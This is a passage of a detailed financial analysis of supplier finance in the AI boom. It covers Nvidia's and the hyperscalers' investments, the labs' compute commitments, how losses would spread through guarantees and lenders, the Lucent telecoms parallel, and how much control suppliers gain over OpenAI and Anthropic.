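Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products in the quarter to October 2026, or 52% of its revenue. These purchases are the strongest evidence of money from outside the loop. In October 2025 UBS expected the four largest technology companies to have $203 billion of free cash flow that year after paying for their data centres and other investments, so they did not need Nvidia's money to buy chips.

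The hyperscalers' spending has since grown. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, cite a Goldman Sachs estimate of about $765 billion of AI-related capital spending in 2026. The hyperscalers now borrow more, and the ECB's review discusses their growing presence in the euro bond market. Bondholders' money still comes from outside the loop, since bondholders don't sell chips.

But hyperscalers buy some of their chips to rent to labs. OpenAI and Anthropic have together promised to spend more than $500 billion with Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft may pay for its chips with money from Office subscriptions while expecting to recover the cost from OpenAI. It would not need supplier finance to pay Nvidia, but it might order fewer chips if OpenAI could not get such finance.

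Nvidia presents its growth beyond the hyperscalers as evidence of wide demand. Kress said in August that these customers would account for roughly half of its data-centre business (Estrada, 2026, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from…*). Their purchases nearly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion in the quarter to October, which makes Nvidia less dependent on the budgets of a few companies. However, the group includes neoclouds, whose leases and unsold capacity Nvidia supports, as well as industrial companies and governments that may need no help. Nvidia does not publish the split, so it is unclear how much of the growth depends on its own support.

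### The labs' sales against their commitments

A lab's sales to its users show how much money enters the loop from outside, although some of those users are start-ups that pay with their investors' money. Francis reports that Anthropic's amended filing for its initial public offering lists $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute. Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter was $17.0 billion.

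OpenAI has committed $388 billion to Microsoft and Amazon, and UBS mentions a $300 billion agreement between OpenAI and the cloud company Oracle. Together these total $688 billion, excluding the Ohio leases and several smaller deals.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Sales at the latest yearly rate | $68 billion | Nearly $50 billion |
| Compute commitments | $895 billion | At least $688 billion |
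| Commitments divided by yearly sales | About 13 | About 14 |

OpenAI's ratio falls to about 10 if its sales include those through cloud partners, as Anthropic's do. The agreed purchases also run for different periods, and OpenAI may have already used some of its capacity or changed the terms. The ratios are therefore only roughly comparable.

A ratio of 13 is less alarming than it looks because the payments fall due over many years and the labs' sales are growing. About half of Anthropic's commitments, or nearly $450 billion, fall due before the end of 2030. If its sales stayed at $68 billion a year, it would take in only $272 billion from 2027 to 2030, too little to cover those payments even if it spent everything on compute.

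If Anthropic instead spent two thirds of its sales on compute, a share chosen only for illustration, it would need about $670 billion of sales over those four years. Sales would have to grow about 40% a year, to roughly $260 billion in 2030. That would be slow for a young AI company but very fast for a business that already sells $68 billion a year. Anthropic would also have only a third of its sales left for staff and everything else.

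*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that Anthropic rents a whole data centre from xAI and SpaceX for about $1.25 billion a month. That is more than a fifth of Anthropic's current monthly revenue.

Matsuoka also estimates how fast demand must grow across the industry for the planned data centres to cover their costs. Customers usually pay for AI models by the token, a small unit of text. If hardware and software process tokens 30% more efficiently each year, paid use has to roughly double every year for four years. Because of the efficiency gain, each doubling would require only about 54% more capacity. If efficiency improves by 15% a year, paid use has to grow by about 60% a year. Both results assume that the best models keep their high prices. Matsuoka warns that public trackers overstate token growth and that only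 paid use can support the investment.

Francis reports that the consulting firm Bain estimates that sustaining the construction would require a market of $6 trillion a year by 2031, while today's uses of AI would bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion. The gap is much larger than Nvidia's investments could fill, which suggests that supplier finance can bring purchases forward but cannot sustain them for long.

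### Could the labs replace their suppliers' money?

The suppliers' investments matter less if other investors would fund the labs on similar terms. Kress said venture funding for AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and that start-ups spend about 70% of it on compute. Nvidia's $42.4 billion of share purchases over a similar period equals about a tenth of that venture funding. But the venture total probably includes money from Nvidia, Amazon and Google.

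Not all the remaining investors are independent either. SoftBank had committed nearly $65 billion to OpenAI by July 2026, funded partly by a $40 billion short-term loan, and a SoftBank subsidiary is OpenAI's landlord in Ohio.

By 10 November OpenAI had raised $11 billion of a funding round first planned at $30 billion, according to Francis. It was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion a few months earlier, so investors may have objected to the price more than to the company. OpenAI might have raised the full amount at a lower valuation.

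Anthropic's IPO will be a better test, because most stock market investors have no chips or computing to sell it. Investors were discussing a valuation of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion in November, down from $2 trillion a month earlier but above the $965 billion that private investors set in May. If the sale raised tens of billions of dollars, Anthropic could probably do without new money from Google, Amazon and Microsoft for a time, but it would still have to make the purchases it has promised them.

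## Who bears the losses if AI demand falls short?

Shareholders would lose first and probably most. Suppliers that have guaranteed other companies' debts would lose next, followed by the funds and insurers that have lent to data-centre developers and neoclouds. Large banks lend to companies in all of these groups, so they could bear some of the losses too.

Demand can fall short even as AI use grows, because the labs need revenue to meet their purchase commitments, and revenue depends on price as well as use. The ECB named competition from cheaper AI models as one risk to investors' high expectations for AI companies' earnings, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026).

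### From a missed payment to a lender's loss

A lab that ran short of money would probably drop purchases it had not committed to, such as the five optional gigawatts in OpenAI's deal with AMD, before it missed its rent. It might then sell new shares at a lower price, which would make its suppliers reconsider the value of the shares they already held in it. Suppliers' orders and the value of their investments would therefore start to fall before anybody defaulted.

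In the earlier made-up example, a chipmaker bought $10 billion of shares in a lab, and a cloud company borrowed $15 billion and bought $20 billion of chips to serve that lab. Suppose the chipmaker also guaranteed that the chips would be worth at least $10 billion after two years. At that point, the lab stops paying and the cloud company still owes $11 billion.

If the lab loses its users to a rival, the rival needs more computing power and rents the chips. The cloud company keeps repaying its loan, and the chipmaker loses only what it paid for the shares, less the $2 billion they are still worth.

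If customers everywhere spend less on AI than the industry expected, the cloud company can't find anyone else to use the chips and defaults. The lender seizes the chips and sells them for $6 billion, and the chipmaker pays $4 billion under its guarantee. The chipmaker's new orders also fall from $20 billion to $10 billion a year. The table compares the two cases in billions of dollars, assuming the chipmaker keeps 70% of each sale as gross profit.

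| | The lab loses its users to a rival | Demand falls across the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker's loss on its shares | 8 | 8 |
| Chipmaker's payment under the guarantee | 0 | 4 |
| Gross profit the chipmaker misses next year | 0 | 7 |
| **Chipmaker's total** | **8** | **19** |
| Cloud company's loss of its own money in the chips | 0 | 5 |
| Lender's loss | 0 | 1 |

The lender would have lost $5 billion without the guarantee, which shifted four fifths of that loss to the chipmaker. The chipmaker's accounts would not show the missed profit as a loss, though its shareholders would notice it.

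If several lenders seized chips and sold them at about the same time, each sale would lower the price the next lender could get, and suppliers would owe more under their other guarantees. The cheap second-hand chips would also compete with the chipmaker's new ones.

### Why the separate sizes are misleading

Bankers use the term wrong-way risk for an exposure that grows as the other party gets weaker. A residual value guarantee for an AI data centre is a clear case, because the events that would make the tenant default would also lower the building's value.

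Suppose a supplier guarantees that a site will be worth 100. There is a 20% chance of a weak market, in which the site would fetch only 40, compared with 100 in a normal market. The tenant has a 5% chance of defaulting in a normal market and a 30% chance in a weak one.

An analyst who studied defaults and property prices separately would find an overall default risk of 10% and an average shortfall of 12. Multiplying them gives an expected payment of 1.2. But the supplier pays only when a default and a weak market coincide:

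Expected payment = 0.2 × 0.3 × 60 = 3.6

The true figure is three times as high, even though the analyst had both averages right.

Spreading guarantees across more tenants would not protect a supplier much if all the tenants depended on spending on AI. A supplier with ten guarantees would rarely have to pay on more than one or two in the same year if the tenants failed for unrelated reasons, such as bad management. But a drop in AI spending could force it to pay on several at once, in a year when its own sales were also falling.

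Estimating how far losses would spread between companies is much harder. In principle, each company pays the smaller of what it owes and what it has, and what it has depends partly on whether others pay it. If the debts form a loop, a shortfall can come back to the company where it began. An estimate therefore requires the size of every debt, the order in which creditors get paid and the cash each company holds.

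Researchers have so far learned more about how AI organisations are connected than about the amounts at stake. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships among about 9,700 organisations. The paper says such a map could help people study the risk of cascading failure, in which trouble at one heavily used supplier spreads through the network. It also warns that public documents leave out private deals. This is a serious gap for tracing losses, because private loans are a large part of this financing.

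### What the Federal Reserve counted

The Federal Reserve's November 2026 report gives the most detailed official totals. Fed staff found that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together had more than $1 trillion of signed leases that had not yet started, and more than $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*).

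The amounts are undiscounted, so a dollar due in fifteen years counts the same as a dollar due tomorrow. A lease costing $100 million a year for 15 years adds $1.5 billion to the total, but at 6% interest a company could cover it by setting aside about $970 million today. The Fed warned that its figures are not directly comparable with recorded debt. Barr expected that debt to pass $800 billion at the same seven companies by the end of the year.

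Guarantees for other companies are a small part of the total. Cape Fear Advisors rebuilt the figure from the seven companies' own filings and reached $3.18 trillion:

- $1.93 trillion of purchase and supply contracts
- $1.14 trillion of leases that had not started
- $115 billion of guarantees and backstops for other companies, or about 4% of the total

Alphabet had given $51.4 billion of those guarantees, Broadcom $29 billion and Meta $28 billion. Nvidia's $3.5 billion excludes the Ohio guarantee, which it signed in August, after the dates of the filings. Including Ohio, guarantees come to about 7%.

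Most of the $3 trillion is therefore rent and orders that these companies must pay for themselves. If demand fell, Microsoft would still have to pay for the $329.1 billion of leases it had signed but not started, even if it couldn't find customers for the space. Those payments would hurt Microsoft's shareholders but protect the landlords and their lenders.

The survey in the Fed's report deserves less weight than its headline result received, because it covered few people and they had different risks in mind. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that 87% of the 23 market contacts the New York Fed questioned in September and October named AI as a leading risk to financial stability, up from 50% of 20 contacts in the spring. That is an increase from 10 people to 20. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports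 that they pointed to cyberattacks and a possible fall in share prices as well as complex financing.

### The European Central Bank's larger total

The ECB published a similar count on 18 November and found more than $4 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*. The eighth company is Anthropic, whose $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases would alone explain most of the difference between the two central banks' totals, although the banks used different methods.

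The larger total may partly count the same computing twice, because Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If the machines sat idle, either Anthropic would pay for them or its suppliers would bear the cost, but they would not both lose the full amount.

In a box on the debt behind AI, ECB staff call the hyperscalers' promises to pay for data centres "debt-like in economic terms", although US accounting rules keep a lease off the balance sheet until the company starts using the building. They also argue that chipmakers' financing can "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider". A lender who relied on those expected revenues would lend too much to both.

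In the ECB's pessimistic case, earnings disappoint and the debt gradually moves onto the hyperscalers' balance sheets, which weakens their credit ratings. Lichtenberg compares this to December 2007, when Citigroup chose to take back $49 billion of assets from off-balance-sheet investment vehicles to prevent a fire sale. The hyperscalers would not have that choice, because each lease reaches the balance sheet when its building opens. A company that stopped signing leases tomorrow could still report rising debt for several years.

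### Who holds the riskier debt

When a data centre loses value, its owners lose money first, then its riskier lenders, then its safer lenders. Suppose a site costs 100, with 20 from the owners, 20 from the riskier lenders and 60 from the safer lenders. If the site later sells for 70, the owners lose everything, the riskier lenders get back 10 of their 20, and the safer lenders get back all 60. The safer lenders lose money only if the value falls by more than 40%.

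According to the Fed, the riskier debt is mostly held by high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (funds that lend to smaller businesses and sell shares to the public) and other private lenders. The losses would therefore reach people who may not know they have invested in AI, such as those saving through a bond fund.

Some economists consider pension funds and insurers safer holders than banks. Slok (2026), chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued in a paper for the ECB's annual forum that they can hold a 20-year asset because they have no depositors who could withdraw their money overnight. He also cited research finding that insurers help to steady prices in downturns. Apollo has a commercial interest in this view, since it manages insurers' money and lends to companies building AI infrastructure. The argument is sound for buildings and power connections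 but weaker for chips, which lose most of their value within a few years. ECB staff listed loans that outlast the assets they financed among the similarities to 2008.

Recent evidence from business development companies supports both sides. 樊 reports that their prices had fallen, investors were withdrawing more than they put in, and funds were still limiting withdrawals. The limits prevent a rush to sell, as Slok would expect. However, neoclouds regularly need new loans, and a fund with net withdrawals cannot easily finance the next data centre.

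### What banks could lose

The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to companies involved in financing advanced computing. This includes loans to large technology companies and electricity utilities, many of which would survive a slump in AI, as well as loans to developers and private credit funds. As an illustration, if banks lost 5% of this, they would lose about $50 billion, less than Nvidia earned in the July quarter. The Fed described the banking system as sound and tests the largest banks' exposures every year.

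In December, Fed officials acknowledged that their existing data may miss banks' indirect exposure to AI and data centres, according to International Business Times' *Fed Officials Say Supervisors May be Missing Banks' AI Lending Risks* (2026). If a bank lends to a private credit fund and the fund lends to a neocloud, the bank's records show a loan to a fund. Volkova (2026), in *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit*, reported a Boston Fed finding that bank lending to private credit funds has grown over the past decade and that outsiders have limited information about it.

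European banks appear to have less at stake. The ECB does not consider their direct exposure material, but it warns that they have close ties to other investors who could lose money. Its simulation of a severe private credit shock earlier in the year found limited direct losses for euro-area financial institutions. It added that private credit could become a "potential amplifier of stress" if lending to AI companies kept growing quickly, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

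Barr reached a similar judgment in his November speech. He worried less about direct losses, because the debt behind the boom was still limited and large banks had plenty of capital, according to EconoTimes. He worried more about hedge funds, which borrow heavily to buy shares and might have to sell them quickly.

Suppose a fund has $10 million of its own and borrows $40 million to buy $50 million of shares. If the shares fall 10%, the fund loses $5 million, half of its own money. To restore the original ratio of shares to its own money, it has to sell $20 million of its remaining $45 million of shares, which pushes prices down for other holders. 樊 reports that hedge funds' borrowing was at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, and that a small number of funds accounted for much of it.

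Barr also said that hidden risks "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts". If investors cannot tell which funds hold the bad loans, they may sell their shares in all of them.

### Lucent, Nortel and the telecoms bust

Telecoms equipment makers went through much of this sequence after 2000. Their customers included new phone and internet companies that wanted to build networks faster than they could pay for them. By late 2000 Lucent, the largest US maker, had committed about $8.1 billion in loans and guarantees to its customers, equal to roughly a quarter of its yearly sales. Nortel, its Canadian rival, had extended about $3.1 billion, of which about $1.4 billion was outstanding.

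In 1998 Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which connected office buildings to phone and internet services by radio. In April 2001 Lucent refused to lend any more, and Winstar missed a payment to its bondholders and filed for bankruptcy within days. Winstar owed Lucent about $700 million.

A court later ordered Lucent to return about $188 million that Winstar had repaid a few months before failing. US bankruptcy law makes it easier to recover such payments from insiders, and the court found that Lucent had enough influence over Winstar to count as one. Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment it did not need so that Lucent could report higher sales. A supplier that uses its power over a customer this way can end up worse off than an ordinary lender.

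Lucent set aside about $3.5 billion for bad debts and customer loans in its 2001 and 2002 financial years. It was hurt more by the fall in its sales, from about $29 billion in 2000 to $12 billion in 2002, as customers that had never borrowed from it also stopped buying. Nortel reported a loss of about $27 billion for 2001, much of it from writing down companies it had bought during the boom.

In May 2004 the SEC charged Lucent with improperly recording about $1.1 billion of revenue and $470 million of pre-tax profit in its 2000 financial year. Lucent's managers were under pressure to keep sales growing, and according to the SEC, some of them won orders by offering customers credits and side agreements that they kept out of the contracts. The SEC did not object to Lucent's loans to customers. Lucent settled without admitting the charges and paid a $25 million penalty for failing to cooperate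 with the investigation.

### What is different now

Today's suppliers are far more profitable than Lucent was. Lucent's commitments to its customers equaled about seven years of profit at its 2000 level. Nvidia's guarantees and its commitments to rent capacity from neoclouds total at most about $150 billion, or about two and a half quarters of profit at the rate of its July quarter. But Nvidia has promised more than Lucent did relative to sales, about 40% of its revenue over the past year.

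The hyperscalers also paid for most of their early spending from their own cash flow. Barr said their cumulative capital spending and borrowing had not yet passed those of telecoms companies in the cycle that began in 1995, but 樊 reports that the pace of investment could soon exceed that of the telecoms boom. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. That debt made up about 31% of this year's borrowing by non-financial companies with strong credit ratings, up from less than 6% three years earlier.

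Another difference from the telecoms boom is that customers are using the new capacity. By common estimates, companies were using less than 5% of their fibre-optic cable when that boom ended, whereas AI chips are in heavy use today and buyers are waiting for more. That is good evidence that the computing is useful, but weaker evidence that users will pay enough for it, because the labs are still spending investors' money to provide it.

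Unused fibre kept much of its usefulness, so later companies could buy it cheaply and put it into service. A chip that sat idle for five years would be worth very little. Lenders who took over AI buildings and their power supply might recover some of their money in the next boom, but those who took over the chips would have to find a customer soon.

### Could the largest companies absorb the losses?

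There is a good case that the largest companies could absorb the losses. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have large businesses that do not depend on AI labs, and Nvidia could pay its largest guarantee in full from two quarters of profit at the July rate. *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin from January 2026, concluded that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". The telecoms bust also offers some reassurance. Cisco, which had more cash than Lucent or Nortel, survived and remained the leading maker of network equipment, although its shares fell by more than 80%.

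However, a fall in demand would reduce the profits that are supposed to absorb the losses. If Nvidia's revenue had been half as large in the July quarter, its gross profit would have been about $36 billion lower, a reduction equal to more than half of its operating income. Nvidia had also promised its suppliers $390 billion by October, more than three times the maximum it could owe under its guarantees. It could delay or resell some of those purchases, but Cisco faced a smaller version of the same problem in 2001 and wrote off $2.25 billion of parts and equipment it could not sell.

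The losses would be spread unevenly. Oracle has a $300 billion agreement with OpenAI and much less income from other businesses than Microsoft or Alphabet. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle would still owe rent on many of the data centres it had leased to serve the contract.

A large company can survive without rescuing its customers. Lucent outlived Winstar by refusing to lend to it. Nvidia's Ohio guarantee does not cover the chips, so anyone lending OpenAI the money to buy them would need separate protection. A supplier under pressure from its own shareholders would also have good reason to stop investing in labs and cloud start-ups, even those that depend on the money.

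A fall in share prices could do great harm even if every guarantee held and no bank lost money. Investors valued Nvidia at $3.7 trillion in mid-November, so a 30% fall would cost them about $1.1 trillion, more than the largest US banks' entire exposure. Barr warned that disappointing returns could slow the economy, as companies cut investment and spending and consumers spent less. Fed chair Kevin Warsh said in November that Fed staff had begun to model disappointing returns and other possible outcomes from AI.

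## How much control do suppliers gain over AI developers?

Suppliers have almost no votes in OpenAI or Anthropic, but they can influence a lab in other ways. A supplier's contract may entitle it to see the lab's private information, advise on decisions or be the lab's only cloud provider. A long spending commitment ties the lab to the supplier for years. The supplier also decides which customers get scarce chips first and whether to invest in the lab's next funding round, and it can use either decision as pressure without any special contractual right.

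### What the FTC found in three partnerships

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, ordered five companies to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The companies' evidence ends in September 2024. To protect trade secrets, the staff often wrote that "at least one" partnership contained a term, without naming the companies. They did not judge whether anyone had broken the law.

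The staff found that suppliers gained little formal control through shares. According to press reports, Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic. Microsoft had a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board but gave it up in 2024. Earlier, one person had served on both Microsoft's and OpenAI's boards for more than three years.

The cloud companies gained more from their contracts. At least one could advise its lab and receive advance notice of important decisions. At least one lab effectively had to keep the models on its partner's cloud as good as those on its own service. It also could not release a new model itself before launching it on the partner's cloud. A delay by the cloud company could therefore presumably hold up a release, though these terms did not let the company veto a model.

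Cloud companies also learned a lot about the labs. At least one saw its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends, and one called its partnership a "crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. Another described its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. This information makes a supplier a stronger rival and less dependent on the lab, which helps it in the next negotiation.

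The staff found documents suggesting that several companies linked their investments in AI labs to the labs' cloud contracts, although one cloud company had said publicly that separate teams handled the two. One company's internal list of reasons for a partnership began with the large cloud commitment.

Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said in the agency's announcement that such partnerships "can create lock-in". Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, dissented from part of the FTC staff report, and another commissioner joined him. The staff listed lock-in as something to watch and did not claim to have measured it.

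In November 2023, Microsoft showed how much it could influence OpenAI without a seat on its board. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and OpenAI reinstated him within days. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft could continue the work: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." Microsoft could make that offer because it had chips and rights to OpenAI's technology. However, the offer might have achieved little if the staff had been less loyal to Altman.

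### Who can vote at Anthropic

Amazon and Google still have no votes on Anthropic's ordinary business. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others, including the co-founders | Together 49.9% on most matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters |
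| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

A trust whose members must have no financial interest in Anthropic elects some of the company's directors, and the founders elect the rest through their single F share. Suppliers and public shareholders therefore cannot choose any directors while that share exists.

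Class N shares have the same economic rights as Class A shares. They generally convert into Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so someone who buys Amazon's shares can gain voting rights that Amazon lacks. In April, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and non-voting shares at about $74 billion, according to Fortune (2026). That was roughly a fifth of Anthropic's February valuation.

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the F share, and with it the founders' control, disappears if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days. Class A shareholders would then elect the minority of directors, and the trust would still elect the majority.

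The trust may have less power than the table suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. Neither point gives Amazon or Google more control, but together they mean that Anthropic's independence from its suppliers depends heavily on its seven founders, who also own a great deal of its stock.

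Private investors often negotiate protections beyond their votes, such as rights to see accounts or approve major transactions. They usually give up these extra rights when the company goes public, but a supplier may keep similar rights in its commercial contracts.

### What OpenAI's foundation controls

Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI but cannot elect its directors. Under the October 2025 restructuring, only OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can appoint and remove them, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general made this a condition of not opposing the restructuring. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a separate memorandum with OpenAI that recorded the company's commitments.

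Two of Delaware's conditions directly affect how much control suppliers can gain over OpenAI. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.

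These rules leave OpenAI's directors free to weigh shareholders' interests in other decisions. Directors could treat a $100 billion computing contract as an ordinary commercial matter when they sign it, even though it might well affect safety later by making OpenAI need revenue sooner.

The foundation and the company can also share directors. Delaware required that, within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the company's board, but the others can serve on both. Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's directors did try to do so when they dismissed Altman in 2023, but he returned within days, which supports Weissman's argument.

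### Fewer exclusive rights, larger bills

OpenAI has regained much of the freedom it gave up to Microsoft. It had described Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider since 2019. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft gave up that exclusivity in the 2025 restructuring. The companies loosened their agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) says it can now sell all its products through any cloud company, and that Microsoft's licence to its models and products, which runs to 2032, is no longer exclusive.

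Microsoft kept some advantages. OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to. OpenAI will also pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Under the licence, OpenAI could not end Microsoft's access to its models in a dispute.

Meanwhile, the labs' spending commitments have grown enormously.

| Means of influence | Up to September 2024 | Late 2026 |
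|---|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider | OpenAI can use any cloud, but launches first on Azure |
| Access to technology | Several cloud companies had access to their partners' models or methods | Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence until 2032 |
| OpenAI's commitments | "Billions" to Microsoft | $388 billion to Microsoft and Amazon |
| Anthropic's commitment to Amazon | $4 billion over five years | More than $100 billion over ten years |

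Anthropic's yearly commitment to Amazon has grown more than twelvefold. A lab with large commitments to several companies can choose where to put its next order, but it has less freedom to cut its total spending.

### Scarce chips and the cost of switching

A supplier has the most power over a lab when the lab cannot get what it needs elsewhere. According to FTC staff, one cloud company wrote internally in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing. A developer told reporters that getting AI servers was "literally not possible" without an existing contract or payment in advance. Cen and colleagues argue that a company gains power over others that rely on it for scarce inputs, whether or not it owns a stake in them.

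During a shortage, Nvidia could reward loyal customers by delivering their chips first. A lab might then avoid buying chips from Nvidia's rivals without Nvidia asking it to. This influence would be hard to detect, because outsiders cannot see which customers Nvidia supplies first or know what would have happened otherwise.

#### Buying from several chipmakers

The labs' purchases are the best evidence against lock-in. OpenAI has planned 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems and committed to 1 gigawatt of AMD chips, with an option on 5 more. It also planned to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and rents computing capacity from Google's cloud, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm. Nvidia's share of those 8 gigawatts is a little over 60%. Its overall share is probably higher, because much of what OpenAI rents from Microsoft and Oracle also runs on Nvidia chips.

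Anthropic is less dependent on Nvidia. By October 2025, before it agreed to rent Nvidia's systems through Azure, it was using chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. In 2026 it agreed with Amazon on up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity and signed another agreement with Google and Broadcom, according to *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026).

Supplier finance has probably helped the labs to diversify their suppliers. Amazon invested in OpenAI as OpenAI agreed to use its chips, and AMD offered shares. A lab that four suppliers want to fund can use their competing offers to negotiate, instead of having to accept the terms of a single willing funder.

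#### Rewriting the software

Buying a second type of chip is easier than moving existing work onto it, because labs write some of their software for particular chips. Nvidia's CUDA platform worked only with Nvidia's chips when FTC staff studied it, and Amazon's equivalent worked only with Amazon's. Amazon and Google offered their own chips only through their own clouds, so a lab leaving those chips would also have to change its cloud provider.

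Moving to a new cloud provider can take a long time even for a small lab. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure. FTC staff noted that changes to OpenAI's public code suggest it was still moving them in December 2020, 17 months later.

But the cost of switching chips matters less to a lab that buys a lot of compute. Suppose, as an invented example, that moving a lab's software to another chip would take 200 engineers one year, at $1 million each. The $200 million bill would deter a start-up that spends $100 million a year on compute, but a lab that spends $10 billion a year would recover it within a year if the new chips were 2% cheaper. The labs' current commitments are larger still, and their own coding models may have made rewriting software cheaper since 2024.

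Delay would probably hurt a large lab more than the expense of switching, because its engineers would be rewriting old software while a rival improved its models. A lab can avoid this by keeping existing work on its current chips and putting new work on the new supplier's. This is easy while its computing capacity doubles every year, since half of the capacity is then new. If growth stopped, the lab could switch suppliers only by moving existing work. Switching would therefore be hardest in a downturn, when a lab would most want a cheaper supplier.

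### Money for the next funding round

When FTC staff wrote their report, cloud companies were by far the largest source of funding for OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab that expects to need more money from the same investor next year has good reason to keep it happy, whatever its contracts require.

Anthropic is now much less exposed to that pressure. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and it took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Its shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November (Negi, 2026, *Anthropic IPO & Cap Table*). If Amazon refused to invest again, Anthropic could pay its bills for some time and sell shares to the public. But its cash would cover less than a third of the nearly $450 billion in commitments due by the end of 2030.

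OpenAI is in a weaker position, since it was still far short of its latest fundraising target in early November.

Suppliers can also attach conditions to money they have already promised. Most of Google's and Amazon's latest commitments to Anthropic depend on milestones. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon also has a credit facility that lets Anthropic borrow more as Amazon delivers more computing to it. This gives Anthropic an incentive to stay with Amazon, even though it could leave.

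Suppliers may also care less than other investors about wasted computing. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that an ordinary investor presses a start-up to keep its computing costs down, but an investor that sells the computing has no reason to do so. Nvidia's incentives fit this argument. If OpenAI wastes $1 on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia earns about 75 cents of gross profit and loses less than 4 cents on its stake, because it owns less than 4% of OpenAI's shares. Microsoft owns 27%, so it would gain from waste on Azure only if it made more than 27 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales.

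Nvidia cannot set OpenAI's budget, and OpenAI's other shareholders and employees lose money when it wastes compute, so Grogan goes too far in saying that the discipline "disappears entirely". Grogan also wrote in March that the financing structure behind the labs' valuations was collapsing, yet in May private investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, up from $380 billion in February.

### When the lab has the upper hand

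A lab can also gain influence over its supplier. If OpenAI earned all the AMD shares its warrant allows, it would own about 8% of AMD and be one of the company's largest shareholders. It had earned none of them by late September.

For now, OpenAI probably has more influence over AMD as a customer than it would have with 8% of the votes. AMD wants OpenAI to buy the 5 gigawatts that remain optional, so it has a strong reason to consider OpenAI's needs when it designs its next chips. The FTC staff similarly found that cloud companies' partnerships with AI labs included plans to develop the cloud companies' own chips around the labs' models.

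Large customers can also demand low prices. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips at steep discounts.

Microsoft's dealings with OpenAI are the strongest evidence that AI developers also have power over their suppliers. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest outside shareholder and main supplier, yet it gave up exclusive rights twice in seven months. When OpenAI made Amazon the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, its platform for managing AI agents, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft. It may have judged that a dispute would endanger OpenAI's $250 billion of Azure purchases and its own OpenAI shares, and that these were worth more than exclusivity.

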